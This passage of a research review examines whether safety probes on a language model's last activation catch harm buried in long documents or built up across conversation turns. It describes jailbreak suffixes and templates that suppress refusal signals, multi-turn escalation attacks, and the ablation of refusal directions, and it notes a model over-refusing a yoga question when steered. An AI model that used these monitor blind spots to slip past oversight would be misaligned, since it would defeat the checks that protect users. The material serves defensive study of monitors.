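# Whether late-position transformer activations integrate harmful meaning spread across a long context

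## What it means for a late activation to integrate a conversation

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that continues text. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design from 2017 that turns each piece of the input into a long list of numbers and revises the lists over many rounds of computation. Researchers call such a list a hidden state, or an activation. The hidden states exist before the model starts writing its reply, so a small classifier can read them and stop a dangerous request early. Many of these classifiers read only the hidden state at the end of the input, because the transformer computes it with access to everything that came before. But that state may still not reflect the meaning of the whole conversation when the harm sits deep in a long document or builds up over many messages.

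### From a conversation to a single vector

A model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for programmers, explains that chat models continue this sequence just as other language models do. A chat template turns the separate messages into the sequence by adding marker tokens. The guide explains that a template can also add tokens at the end to open the model's reply. The "last position" of a conversation is therefore often a marker that the template added.

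At every position the transformer keeps a vector of a few thousand numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update in this form (leaving out some rescaling):

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, so only attention moves information from one position to another. An attention head computes a query vector q at the current position, and a key vector k and a value vector v at every position it can draw on. The weight on position j is exp(q·kⱼ/√d) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all available positions, where d is the number of entries in q. The head takes the weighted average of the value vectors, transforms it and adds the result to the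 state at the current position. Each layer runs many heads in parallel.

The models considered here use causal attention, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that the state at position t therefore depends only on tokens 1 to t. In a conversation of 10,000 tokens, the state at position 5,000 cannot depend on the second half. The state at position 10,000 can depend on the whole conversation, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from that state. These are the only structural reasons for reading the last position.

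"Last position" can refer to more than one token, though. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared the final token of the user's instruction with the final token of the whole input, which comes a few tokens later, after the template's markers. At the last instruction token, hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the final input token, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a study of replies already under way, reports that harmful and harmless cases separate far better at reply-opening markers inserted partway through an answer than at the words the model has generated.

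*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that activations at the template token where the model commits to a reply varied along roughly 9 to 15 effective dimensions in four open models. At positions inside the text, the number was above 33 in each of the three models with a reported comparison. Nine to 15 is a small number for a state meant to sum up a conversation, but effective dimensions count the directions in which states vary most, and small differences in other directions can still carry information.

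### Probes, pooling and error rates

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state h as input. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in h by a weight from w, adds up the products and adds a constant b to get the score w·h + b. To find w and b, a researcher runs labelled prompts through the model, saves the hidden states, and adjusts both until harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low.

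An even simpler method, which requires no fitting, is to subtract the average state over harmless prompts from the average over harmful ones. The difference is a direction in hidden-state space, and a new prompt's score is how far its state lies along that direction. The same subtraction with refused and answered prompts gives a refusal direction. Researchers can also add such a vector to the model's states, or remove it, and see whether the behaviour changes.

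Probes interest companies because they are cheap to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model has already computed the states a probe uses. Using a second language model of similar strength as a monitor, by contrast, could double the cost of serving a request. The paper's work informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

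A probe on the last position gives one score, while a monitor that reads every position gets thousands and has to pool them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the common choices: keep only the last token's score, average the per-token scores, or learn how much weight to give each token. The choice matters a great deal in long inputs. Suppose 20 tokens in a 10,000-token document are harmful and score +5, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.988, compared with −1 for a fully harmless document, and any noise will swamp that difference. The maximum is +5, which catches the passage easily, but with this method a single stray high score among 10,000 can also set off a false alarm.

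The operator sets a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs the monitor flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds to minimise a weighted mix of the two, with the heaviest weight on false positives in ordinary, unrelated use.

Many academic studies report AUROC instead, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can make a monitor look better than it is in use. Suppose a threshold of 5 worked on single prompts, but in long conversations harmful cases score between 3 and 4 and harmless ones between 1 and 2. The AUROC is 1.0, but a monitor using that threshold misses every harmful case.

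### What depends on the last state

In some systems, a harmful prompt missed at the last position gets no second check. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examines one of these, SafeSwitch, where a probe on the final prompt token determines whether a second safety stage runs. If the probe's score is too low, the model answers without that stage.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) changes the hidden state as well as reading it. It trains a function b(h) to be zero or more for hidden states from safe answers and negative for states from unsafe ones. While the model writes, the method pushes any state with a negative b towards the region where b is at least zero, changing it as little as possible. The idea comes from control engineering, where someone who knows how a robot moves can prove that it will never leave a safe area. Nobody knows the boundary of a language model's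 safe area in advance, so the method learns one from labelled answers, and the paper makes its guarantees conditional on the learned boundary capturing the intended safety property. If the harm in a conversation never moves the state across that boundary, the method does not correct for it.

They justify training on these states partly by arguing that each one contains information about the user's query and the answer so far, not just the current token. This is true, but it is a weaker claim than it sounds.

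### Present, readable, used

"The last state integrates the conversation" can mean three things. The first is that the combined meaning is *present*, so that some decoder, however complex, could recover it from the state. A stronger claim is that the meaning is *readable*, so that a given probe, trained on given data, does recover it. The third is that the model *uses* the meaning, so that it refuses because of the conversation's combined meaning.

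In a literal sense, information about the whole prompt is almost always present in the last token's state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer with random starting weights and ordinary gradient training, two different prompts get different last-token states with probability one. The distance between the two states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so small that random starting weights have probability zero of landing in it. To rule out the first case, the proof only needs one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states, such as one where the last position attends almost entirely to the first token where they diverge. Training does not push the weights into the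 small set. The group also ran billions of comparisons on six existing models and found no two prompts with the same state.

So the last state identifies the whole conversation, and therefore its meaning. This should not reassure anyone who runs a monitor, because two states count as different even if they differ only in a remote decimal place. The theorem also doesn't cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory. The algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built to recover the text uses the states at every position in turn, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. Even a reader that could reconstruct 10,000 tokens from that state would then have to work out what they meant, so it would be doing the integration itself.

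The presence of information in a hidden state means little unless the decoder used to extract it is limited. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a decoder is needed to do so. Barez and colleagues recommend checking the decoder with a control task, in which the training examples are given random labels to test how well the probe learns them. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its success on the real ones is poor evidence about the hidden state.

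A probe can miss meaning that is present in an activation. Doda trained final-token probes on plain harmful and harmless requests. On OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the probe caught 95.0% of new harmful requests. It caught 63.6% when Doda wrapped the same requests in jailbreak templates, which disguise a request, for example as role play. The prompt still contained the request, and the theorem implies that the final state still differed from the state for any harmless prompt. Doda therefore cautions that a miss at the final token does not show that the harmful content is absent.

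A model can also fail to act on meaning that a probe can read from its activations. Zhao and colleagues found that when a model accepted harmful requests, its states at the last instruction token still tended to fall in the harmful group, so a probe there could have flagged many of those requests. Some jailbreaks in their data lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high.

Reblitz-Richardson found a similar gap by intervening in the model OLMo-3. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero, while a probe for moral content stayed at 100% accuracy and the model's moral judgments barely changed. Another test swapped parts of the hidden state between matched requests. As the swapped part grew, refusal levelled off after roughly one direction's worth of harm information, while moral judgment kept responding. That test covers 42 pairs of requests in one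 model, and in Llama, a model from another family, refusal seemed to draw on broader moral content.

Only intervention experiments give evidence about whether the model uses the information in an activation. Researchers delete a direction from the state, or copy it in from another prompt, and see whether the output changes. A change is good evidence that the model uses that information. No change is harder to interpret, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. The model's own refusals depend on use, but use doesn't matter much for an outside monitor, which requires only that the harm be readable from the activation.

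### Buried, escalating and combined harm

How much integration a monitor needs depends on how the harm is spread. In *buried* harm, a short harmful passage sits inside much harmless text. For example, a user pastes in forty pages of ordinary code with a paragraph in the middle requesting a working break-in to a named company's network. That paragraph is harmful on its own, so the last state only has to retain it. A monitor that scores every position may not need the last state, which is why Kramár and colleagues built probes that take the highest-scoring token.

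*Escalating* harm builds in small steps. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) use a four-question conversation to study how a model's hidden states respond to multi-turn jailbreaks. The user asks what the Finns used for defence in the Winter War of 1939–40, then about homemade defences, then about one improvised weapon by name, and finally "how did they make them?" The first three questions could come from a school lesson. The fourth is harmful only because "them" refers to the weapon named in the third.

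The model's answer is about the right weapon, so it has worked out the reference and, to that extent, integrated the earlier turns. Yet it refuses the same request when a user makes it outright. Connecting the topic across turns is evidently different from identifying what kind of request the conversation has become, and a study that measures one may show little about the other.

In *combined* harm, no single message is a harmful request, even after every "them" has been resolved. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) describes harmfulness that may be distributed over individually benign turns and emerge only from the accumulated context. For example, a man might ask for an explanation of a court order that keeps him away from his former wife, a nurse at a certain clinic. Twenty messages later he asks when the clinic's evening shift ends, and some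 time after that which exit the staff use. Each question is ordinary on its own, so scoring each message separately and keeping the highest score misses the harm. A monitor that relies on hidden states alone and reads them one at a time can catch it only if a single state represents both the court order and the staff exit, which is possible only after the last question has arrived.

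## The argument from attention, and the limits theory has put on it since 2017

To catch the man asking about the clinic, a monitor on the last position needs one vector that reflects both a court order from early in the conversation and a question about a staff exit at its end. What attention can do and what training rewards are both sound reasons to expect such a vector, but neither guarantees it.

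### How attention can join distant passages

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper behind the transformer, writes the weighted averages that a head computes, for all positions at once, as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the query, key and value vectors, one position per row. The scores inside the brackets are the logits. Softmax takes their exponentials and divides each by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one.

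A single head can therefore copy information from one earlier position. If the query at the last position matches the key at "exit" much better than any other key, nearly all the attention weight goes to that key, and the head's output is close to the value vector at "exit". A second head in the same layer can copy from the court order. The MLP that follows receives both copies in one vector, so it can compute something that depends on both.

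This only works in one layer if the last position already has queries that match both passages. Often the model has to find one thing before it can look for the next, and that takes more layers. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) used a toy task of this sort. Each sequence opens with random tokens and continues with tokens drawn from those that most often followed "A" in the opening. A first attention layer has to mark each position with the preceding token before a second layer can gather the positions marked "A".

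Intermediate positions can also hold summaries. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave the small open model Pythia-2.8b stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both get an invitation to a gala, and the story breaks off at "John feels very". The model should continue with "excited" if John loves parties and "nervous" if he hates them.

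The group then replaced the value vectors at chosen positions with those from a story where the preferences were reversed. They froze the attention weights so that every head still attended to the same positions. Replacing a whole preference phrase, including its comma, reduced the model's lean towards the right answer by 75%. Replacing only the words reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the comma reduced it by 37%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model had stored the phrase's sentiment there.

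Punctuation mattered more when more text followed it. Tigges and colleagues added irrelevant text after each preference, then divided the effect of changing the full stop by the effect of changing the phrase before it. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 added tokens and 1.15 with 22. In real film reviews that contained commas and that the model had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction at every position lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas lowered it to 82%.

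The interventions show that the model carries sentiment from a phrase, through a comma, to the end of the prompt. But 22 tokens is a very short distance compared with a long conversation. Sentiment is also an easy case, because "John hates parties" expresses it without help from any other sentence. A summary of combined harm can form only at a position after all the parts, and only if some attention head at that position draws on each of them.

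### What training rewards

The model computes the first token of its reply solely from the final-layer state at the last position, so the meaning of the conversation can affect how the reply begins only by changing that state.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, calculates the loss from failing to do this. Suppose two equally common texts call for opposite continuations, with "yes" having probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. If both texts produce the same state, the best possible forecast from that state is 50–50. The average loss is then 0.368 nats (about half a bit) higher than it would be with access to the full text, and no later computation from that state can remove the difference. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, so it pushes the two states apart. Much the same applies to a chat model that has learned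 to refuse harmful requests, since its reply should open differently for harmful and harmless requests.

During training, the later words of the reply also shape the last state. Rofin and colleagues split the training signal that shapes a feature at a given position into three parts. The first comes from predicting the next token. The second, which they call pre-caching, comes from later tokens, whose positions attend back to this one. The third arises because every position uses the same weights, so a feature that is useful in one place also appears in others.

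One study tested pre-caching by training tiny models on children's stories with the training signal from later tokens blocked. The average loss rose substantially, from 2.53 to 3.29, although the blocked models learned simple syntax about as well as unblocked models. Preparing information for later use evidently matters for coherent text.

It is less clear how much of this happens in large models. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compared pre-caching with a more mundane explanation they call breadcrumbs, in which the features that help predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. They found clear pre-caching on synthetic data. On ordinary language, their results leaned towards breadcrumbs, though pre-caching increased with model size. If the breadcrumbs explanation is mostly right, the last state before a reply holds what is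 needed to predict the reply's first token, and anything it holds about the rest of the answer is a by-product.

### What the last state can leave out

Chedid's condition also limits what training requires. A state is "predictively sufficient" if the best forecast from it is as good as the best forecast from the full text. It does not have to preserve anything else. In one of Chedid's examples, a source produces As and Bs from one of two biased coins. The sequences AAB, ABA and BAA all lead to the same forecast because only the count of each letter matters, so a sufficient state can drop their order.

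The model may not need to judge whether a prompt is harmful, either. If it would begin its answers to a harmless question and a disguised harmful one with the same word, the loss on that word does not train it to distinguish the two questions. Prompts that succeed in getting harmful answers, which a monitor most needs to catch, are likely to be cases of this kind.

However, trained models do keep some distinctions that they don't need for the next token. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, harmful requests that models accepted still tended to fall in the harmful group. Rofin and colleagues measured the same thing in a cleaner setting, using a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes recovered the squares that affect which moves are legal next better than the squares that don't, and the gap widened in deeper layers. But the probes still recovered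 the irrelevant squares better than chance. If harm behaves like an irrelevant square, a probe could read it from the last state, but less reliably than something the reply depends on, and the last layers would be a poor place to probe. This is an analogy from a small game-playing model, so it is suggestive at best.

The other objection is that a transformer can reread the context as it writes. It keeps the keys and values of every earlier position, and each new token of the reply attends to all of them. The two-hundredth word of an answer can therefore draw directly on the court order, even if the last state before the answer didn't contain it. The party stories show this on a small scale. The model stored each person's preference at a separate comma, and the heads mainly attended to the comma for the person named at the end.

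*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how long the computation over a prompt stays informative about what the model does later. The study compressed that computation into a code and estimated how much information the code shared with the hidden states at successive generated tokens. The shared information fell quickly in a task based on formal grammars, but persisted or grew in a path-finding task, where an early step commits the model to a route. How long the prompt's states stay informative therefore depends on what the task requires.

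A model could therefore assemble a harmful combination only once its answer needs it, and a probe on the last state before the reply would miss the combination because the model had not yet formed it. Rereading the context during the reply cannot affect the first word, though, so a refusal that begins there has to come from that last state.

Chedid also points out that a layer receives no new input, so the states at all positions taken together cannot gain information about the next token from one layer to the next. Attention can still add such information to the state at a single position by bringing it in from other positions. The last position may "collect" the conversation in this sense, but the full set of states always contains at least as much information about the next token as the last state alone.

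### How irrelevant text dilutes attention

Softmax weights sum to one, so every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose m relevant tokens have logits higher by Δ than those of n irrelevant tokens. Their combined share of the attention is

share = m·exp(Δ) / (m·exp(Δ) + n)

If 20 relevant tokens each have an attention score 3 higher than that of 1,000 irrelevant tokens, each relevant token gets exp(3), or about 20.1, times the weight of an irrelevant one. Together, the relevant tokens get 402/1,402, or about 29%, of the total weight.

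| Irrelevant tokens | Share of attention with an advantage of 3 | Advantage needed for a 29% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29% | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 7.6 |

If there is a hundred times as much irrelevant text, the required logit advantage rises by ln 100, about 4.6. Because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the length, a model that can make its logits sharper can still meet it. If the model stores the passage's meaning at a single full stop, the same calculation applies to that position, but it needs an extra ln 20, or about 3, because it is one token instead of 20.

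*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if a head's logits always lie between two fixed bounds, every token's attention weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens, n, grows. The head therefore eventually cannot concentrate its attention on a few tokens. The paper shows that a finite vocabulary is enough to impose such bounds. In its experiment, a small model was trained on sets of at most 16 items, and its attention became closer to uniform when it was given larger sets.

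How soon this matters depends on the distance between the bounds. If the best token's score can exceed the others by at most 10, that token can still take 69% of the weight among 10,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and about 2% among a million. The theorem describes the limit and doesn't show that a given model gets close to it at a given length. In 2026, however, researchers measured dilution in guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

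Engineers can also multiply the logits by a factor that grows with context length. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) lists several methods that adjust logits to keep attention sharp, including YaRN and scalable softmax. Theorists have disagreed about how fast the factor should grow. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds that geometric models of attention require log n, which matches many practical methods, while models with random Gaussian scores require only √log n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the conflict by showing that the right growth rate depends on how many competing tokens score within each distance of the top one. If the factor is too small, the leading tokens stay mixed together, and if it is too large, attention collapses onto very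 few of them.

A factor of this kind restores only part of the lost share. In the example above, a factor proportional to ln n, set to 1 at the shorter length, would raise the advantage from 3 to 5 at 100,000 tokens. The share would rise from 0.4% to about 3%, still far below the 29% at the shorter length.

*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* also reports that when the factor is too small, attention moves states away from sparse regions of the context and towards dense ones. A short harmful passage in a long, uniform document is presumably a sparse region, so its trace would move towards the subject of the rest of the document.

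Another remedy is to replace softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies α-entmax, a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. Adding such tokens then leaves the other tokens' weights unchanged, so the attention pattern can stay the same at any length.

A passage that gets a small share of attention can still pass information to the last state. That state receives each value vector multiplied by its attention weight, summed over many heads and layers. A passage with 0.4% of the weight in one head may have far more in another, and a large value vector can make up for a small weight.

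### Representational collapse

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved a more direct result about the last state. As a text grows, its last state becomes arbitrarily close to that of the same text with its final token repeated. They call this representational collapse. The proof assumes that token representations stay within fixed bounds and that the effect of positional information fades to zero with distance.

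The proof goes layer by layer. Both versions end in the same token, so their last positions start from the same vector. In the first layer, the extra copy's share of the attention shrinks towards zero as the text grows, and the weights on everything before it become the same in both versions, so the two outputs converge. The second layer then receives nearly identical inputs and produces nearly identical outputs, and the same holds for each later layer. The argument depends on the repeated token because each layer adds to the existing state instead of replacing it, so two different final tokens could keep the states apart.

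This is compatible with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which rules out only a distance of exactly zero. A computer that stores numbers in 16 bits will eventually round the difference away, and the model must then respond to both texts in the same way.

The group measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open Google model. When two strings of ones differed by a single extra one, the gap between their final states was near the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. With random digits, the gap shrank more slowly. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

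They also reported failures in Gemini 1.5, Google's leading model at the time. When they gave it a string of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. It also improved when the prompt included a hint that the answer was not necessarily a one, or when ones and zeros alternated. When asked to count long strings of ones, it answered "100" far more often than any other number. These results are old and are little evidence of what current models can copy. They also don't follow from the collapse theorem, since a string ending in zero and a string ending in one have different last tokens, so the group explains them with a second result.

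### Counting the paths to the last token

The second result concerns over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a network. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes it as the loss or distortion of information when too much has to fit into a vector of fixed size. The usual measure is sensitivity, which is how much the final state changes when one input changes slightly. A sensitivity close to zero means that the information from that input has been lost.

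In a transformer, information from token i reaches the last position along many paths. At each layer it either stays where it is or moves to a later position. Barbero and colleagues proved that

sensitivity of the last state to token i ≤ C × (sum over all paths from i to the last position of the product of the weights along the path)

The weights are attention weights, adjusted for information that stays in place, and C is a constant that depends on the model. Early tokens have many more paths than late ones. In a model with three layers reading five tokens, there are 15 paths from the first token to the final state of the last position, 3 from the fourth and 1 from the fifth. That fits Gemini's difficulty with a zero at the end of a string. With infinitely many layers, and under further assumptions, the final state depends on the first token alone.

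Trained models partly offset this by attending more to recent tokens. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the two tendencies together help explain why language models retrieve information better from the start or end of a long input than from the middle. A harmful paragraph halfway through forty pages of code benefits from neither tendency.

The bound has two weaknesses as evidence about harm. It is an upper limit, so a low value proves that the last state is insensitive to a token, but a high value doesn't prove the opposite. More importantly, the derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the input. In a real model, replacing a harmless sentence with a harmful one can change where the heads attend, which is how a harmful passage would stand out.

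Ordinary conversations are also far from the conditions for collapse, because a harmful conversation and a harmless one rarely differ by just one repeated token at the end. Barbero and colleagues give a counterexample themselves, in which one sequence of attention scores runs 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other 0, 1, 0, 1. The two sets of softmax weights stay about 0.92 apart at any length, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. So differences spread through the whole text need not fade, and an escalating conversation differs from a harmless one over many turns. Harm buried in a long document is closer to the conditions for collapse, because a passage of fixed length gets a smaller share of attention as the document grows. Even so, the theorems don't give a length at which a monitor should expect to stop detecting it.

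### Why so much attention goes to the first token

Trained models direct much of their attention to a token with almost no meaning, which researchers call an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the marker that opens the sequence. In the family's smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, 46% of heads gave the first token an average attention weight of at least 0.8. The figure was 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the largest.

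The group argues that sinks are useful because they limit over-mixing, in which attention's repeated averaging makes the states at different positions more and more alike. When a head has nothing to contribute, its weight can go to a sink with little effect. In Gemma 7B, they examined a head that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The marker's value vector is very small, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the state and effectively switches the head off.

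Two experiments support this account. The first measured how far the effect of changing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", spread to other positions. It spread much further without the opening marker. The second compared small models trained on the same total amount of text but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became common at longer lengths.

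Sinks both help and hinder integration. They help keep states distinct in long inputs, which counters collapse, but they do so by making each state less sensitive to changes elsewhere in the text, such as the addition of a buried harmful sentence. Sinks also make raw attention figures hard to interpret. If 80% of a head's weight goes to the sink, the 29% share in the dilution example falls below 6%, but the relevant tokens keep the same weight relative to the irrelevant ones.

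In *FOCUSFT*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on multi-turn conversations in which a model uses tools. They then measured where the tokens of the model's replies attended in one sample of 4,096 tokens. The first five tokens received 30.1% of the attention, and the system prompt, user messages and tool results together received 13.5%.

They call this attention dilution, although a measurement at one length can't show that attention falls as text is added. The measurement covers a single sample, and it averages over all the reply's tokens, so it doesn't isolate the last position before the reply. It does show that a conversation's content can get a small part of the attention even at a length that is short by current standards.

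At each training step, the group's remedy briefly adapts a few extra weights to the sample and later discards them. It also lets the tokens of the context attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Attention to the context rose to 41.4% during training. On BABILong, a test with facts hidden in long stories, accuracy at 4,000 tokens was 84.4%, compared with 70.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gains came on questions that require several facts, with accuracy on those needing two rising from 51% to 77%. These results are some of the best evidence that poor integration comes partly from training and not only from the architecture.

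This is weaker evidence that the sink was the cause. Two-way attention removes the structural reason for a sink, but on its own it lowered accuracy to 65.4%. The temporary weights alone, with ordinary causal attention, raised accuracy to 82.4%.

### Compressing a context into a few positions

Research on context compression directly tests how much a few late positions can hold. The usual method adds extra tokens, called gist tokens, after a long text and trains the model to gather the text's content into their final states. A decoder then has to answer questions from those states alone. The last position of a chat prompt gets no such training, so one would expect gist tokens to retain the context better.

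Compression still loses a good deal of information. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared existing compressors on small Llama models and found that all did much worse than using the full text. It also tested how well a decoder could reconstruct the original text from the gist states, and the compressors that did worse at reconstruction also did worse at answering questions.

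One cause is that the gist tokens collect overlapping information. Each one computes its attention weights independently, and the group found that their attention patterns were highly correlated. Several tokens drew on the same parts of the text while other parts got little coverage. Adding more late positions to a monitor may therefore provide less new information than it would if each position drew on different parts of the text.

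Depth was another cause. The group trained a separate small compressor on the hidden states from each layer, averaging every four neighbouring positions. Many layers gave useful results, and the final layer gave the worst. Middle layers worked best when the answer was a phrase in the text, while early and late layers contributed more to questions that needed reasoning. The group's method draws on all layers and assigns parts of the text to different slots. It improved the average score by up to 18.5% over strong earlier compressors.

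A safety monitor has an easier job than these decoders, which must be ready for any question about the text. The monitor needs only one judgment, which a single number can hold. But compressors learn to preserve content by training on questions about it, and next-token training teaches a model to preserve information about harm only when harm changes the next token.

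## From single harmful prompts to escalating conversations, 2023 to 2025

The idea that late hidden states encode harm came more from experiments than from theory. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers learned to detect harmfulness and refusal from the last few tokens of a request, and to switch refusal on and off by changing the model's hidden states. Nearly all of these experiments used single short prompts. In 2025, a group at Microsoft tested a probe on escalating conversations. As the group included more of the conversation before a harmful answer, the probe labelled less of that answer as harmful.

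### How the last token became the default

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe a general method for finding a concept in a model's hidden states. They give the model prompts that contain the concept to different degrees, each ending in an unfinished sentence such as "The amount of happiness is". They save one hidden state per prompt, pair up the prompts and subtract one state from the other in each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most.

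They read the state at the last token because these models learn to predict the next token from it. When the model has to complete "The amount of happiness is", that state should contain its estimate. The group also tried the token that names the concept. On a task about how good or bad a situation is, the state at "happiness" gave high accuracy in the middle layers, and the state at the last token gave high accuracy in the middle and later layers. They made the last token their default, but noted that more complex concepts might need a more elaborate procedure.

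For harmfulness, the group used ordinary chat instructions without the unfinished sentence. This weakens the case for using the last token, because they no longer asked the model for an estimate. Still, from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, they found a direction in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, that classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy.

They then added two known jailbreaks to the instructions. A request to begin the reply with an agreeable phrase got past refusal about half the time, and a string of apparent nonsense nearly always did. The direction still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy, so harmfulness remained detectable even when the model complied.

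The group could also make the model act on this signal by pushing each state further along the direction, towards whichever side it was already on. They tested this on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. With the nonsense string attached, refusals of harmful requests rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 98% to 92%.

The direction may still have tracked something correlated with harm rather than harm itself. The harmful instructions came from AdvBench, a list made for testing attacks, and the harmless ones from ShareGPT, where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, so the two sets also differ in style. Zou and colleagues saw a related problem with their immorality direction, which responded to the words "use the gun" even in a harmless reply. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that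 a high AUROC on familiar data is often misleading, because a linear direction can rely on vocabulary or sentence structure instead of meaning.

### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of the hidden state that makes a model refuse. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the average hidden states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token between the instruction and the reply. Each difference was a candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would give 160 candidates. They tested each candidate on further instructions and kept the one that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, with little other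 change in behaviour.

To remove the direction, they subtracted the part of each state that lies along it:

new state = state − (r̂ · state) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one. They removed the direction at every layer and every token. Before the removal, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Afterward, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse more often on a set of 100 harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

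This is strong evidence that the models use the direction, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues selected the direction for its effect on refusal, without testing whether it measures harm. They accept that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. Their interventions also changed the states at every token, so the results don't show that the last token's state alone determines whether the model refuses.

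A smaller experiment in the paper bears more directly on integration. The group took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refused and appended a nonsense jailbreak string that makes the model comply. They measured how closely the state at the last token aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the jailbreak string, but stayed high with a random string of the same length.

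They traced the fall to the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at the last token. These heads normally attend to the instruction. With the jailbreak string in place, they mostly attended to the string instead, even though the harmful words were only a short distance back and still available to the last position. Long documents and conversations contain much more text that could draw such heads away from harmful content. However, the experiment covers only one small model and one string, which an attacker had optimised to have this effect.

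The result seems to conflict with the earlier one on Vicuna, where the harmfulness reading survived the same kind of attack. The two directions may measure different things, or the attack may suppress only the end of a longer process. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* reports a pattern of activations at earlier layers and tokens that often persists when such attacks suppress the refusal signal at the end.

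Later work also found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model could not do. The directions were distinct, but steering with any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, summarises a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that families of directions can control refusal.

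*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) still used the same basic method to compare refused and answered prompts. It read activations at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and at the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Circuit breakers

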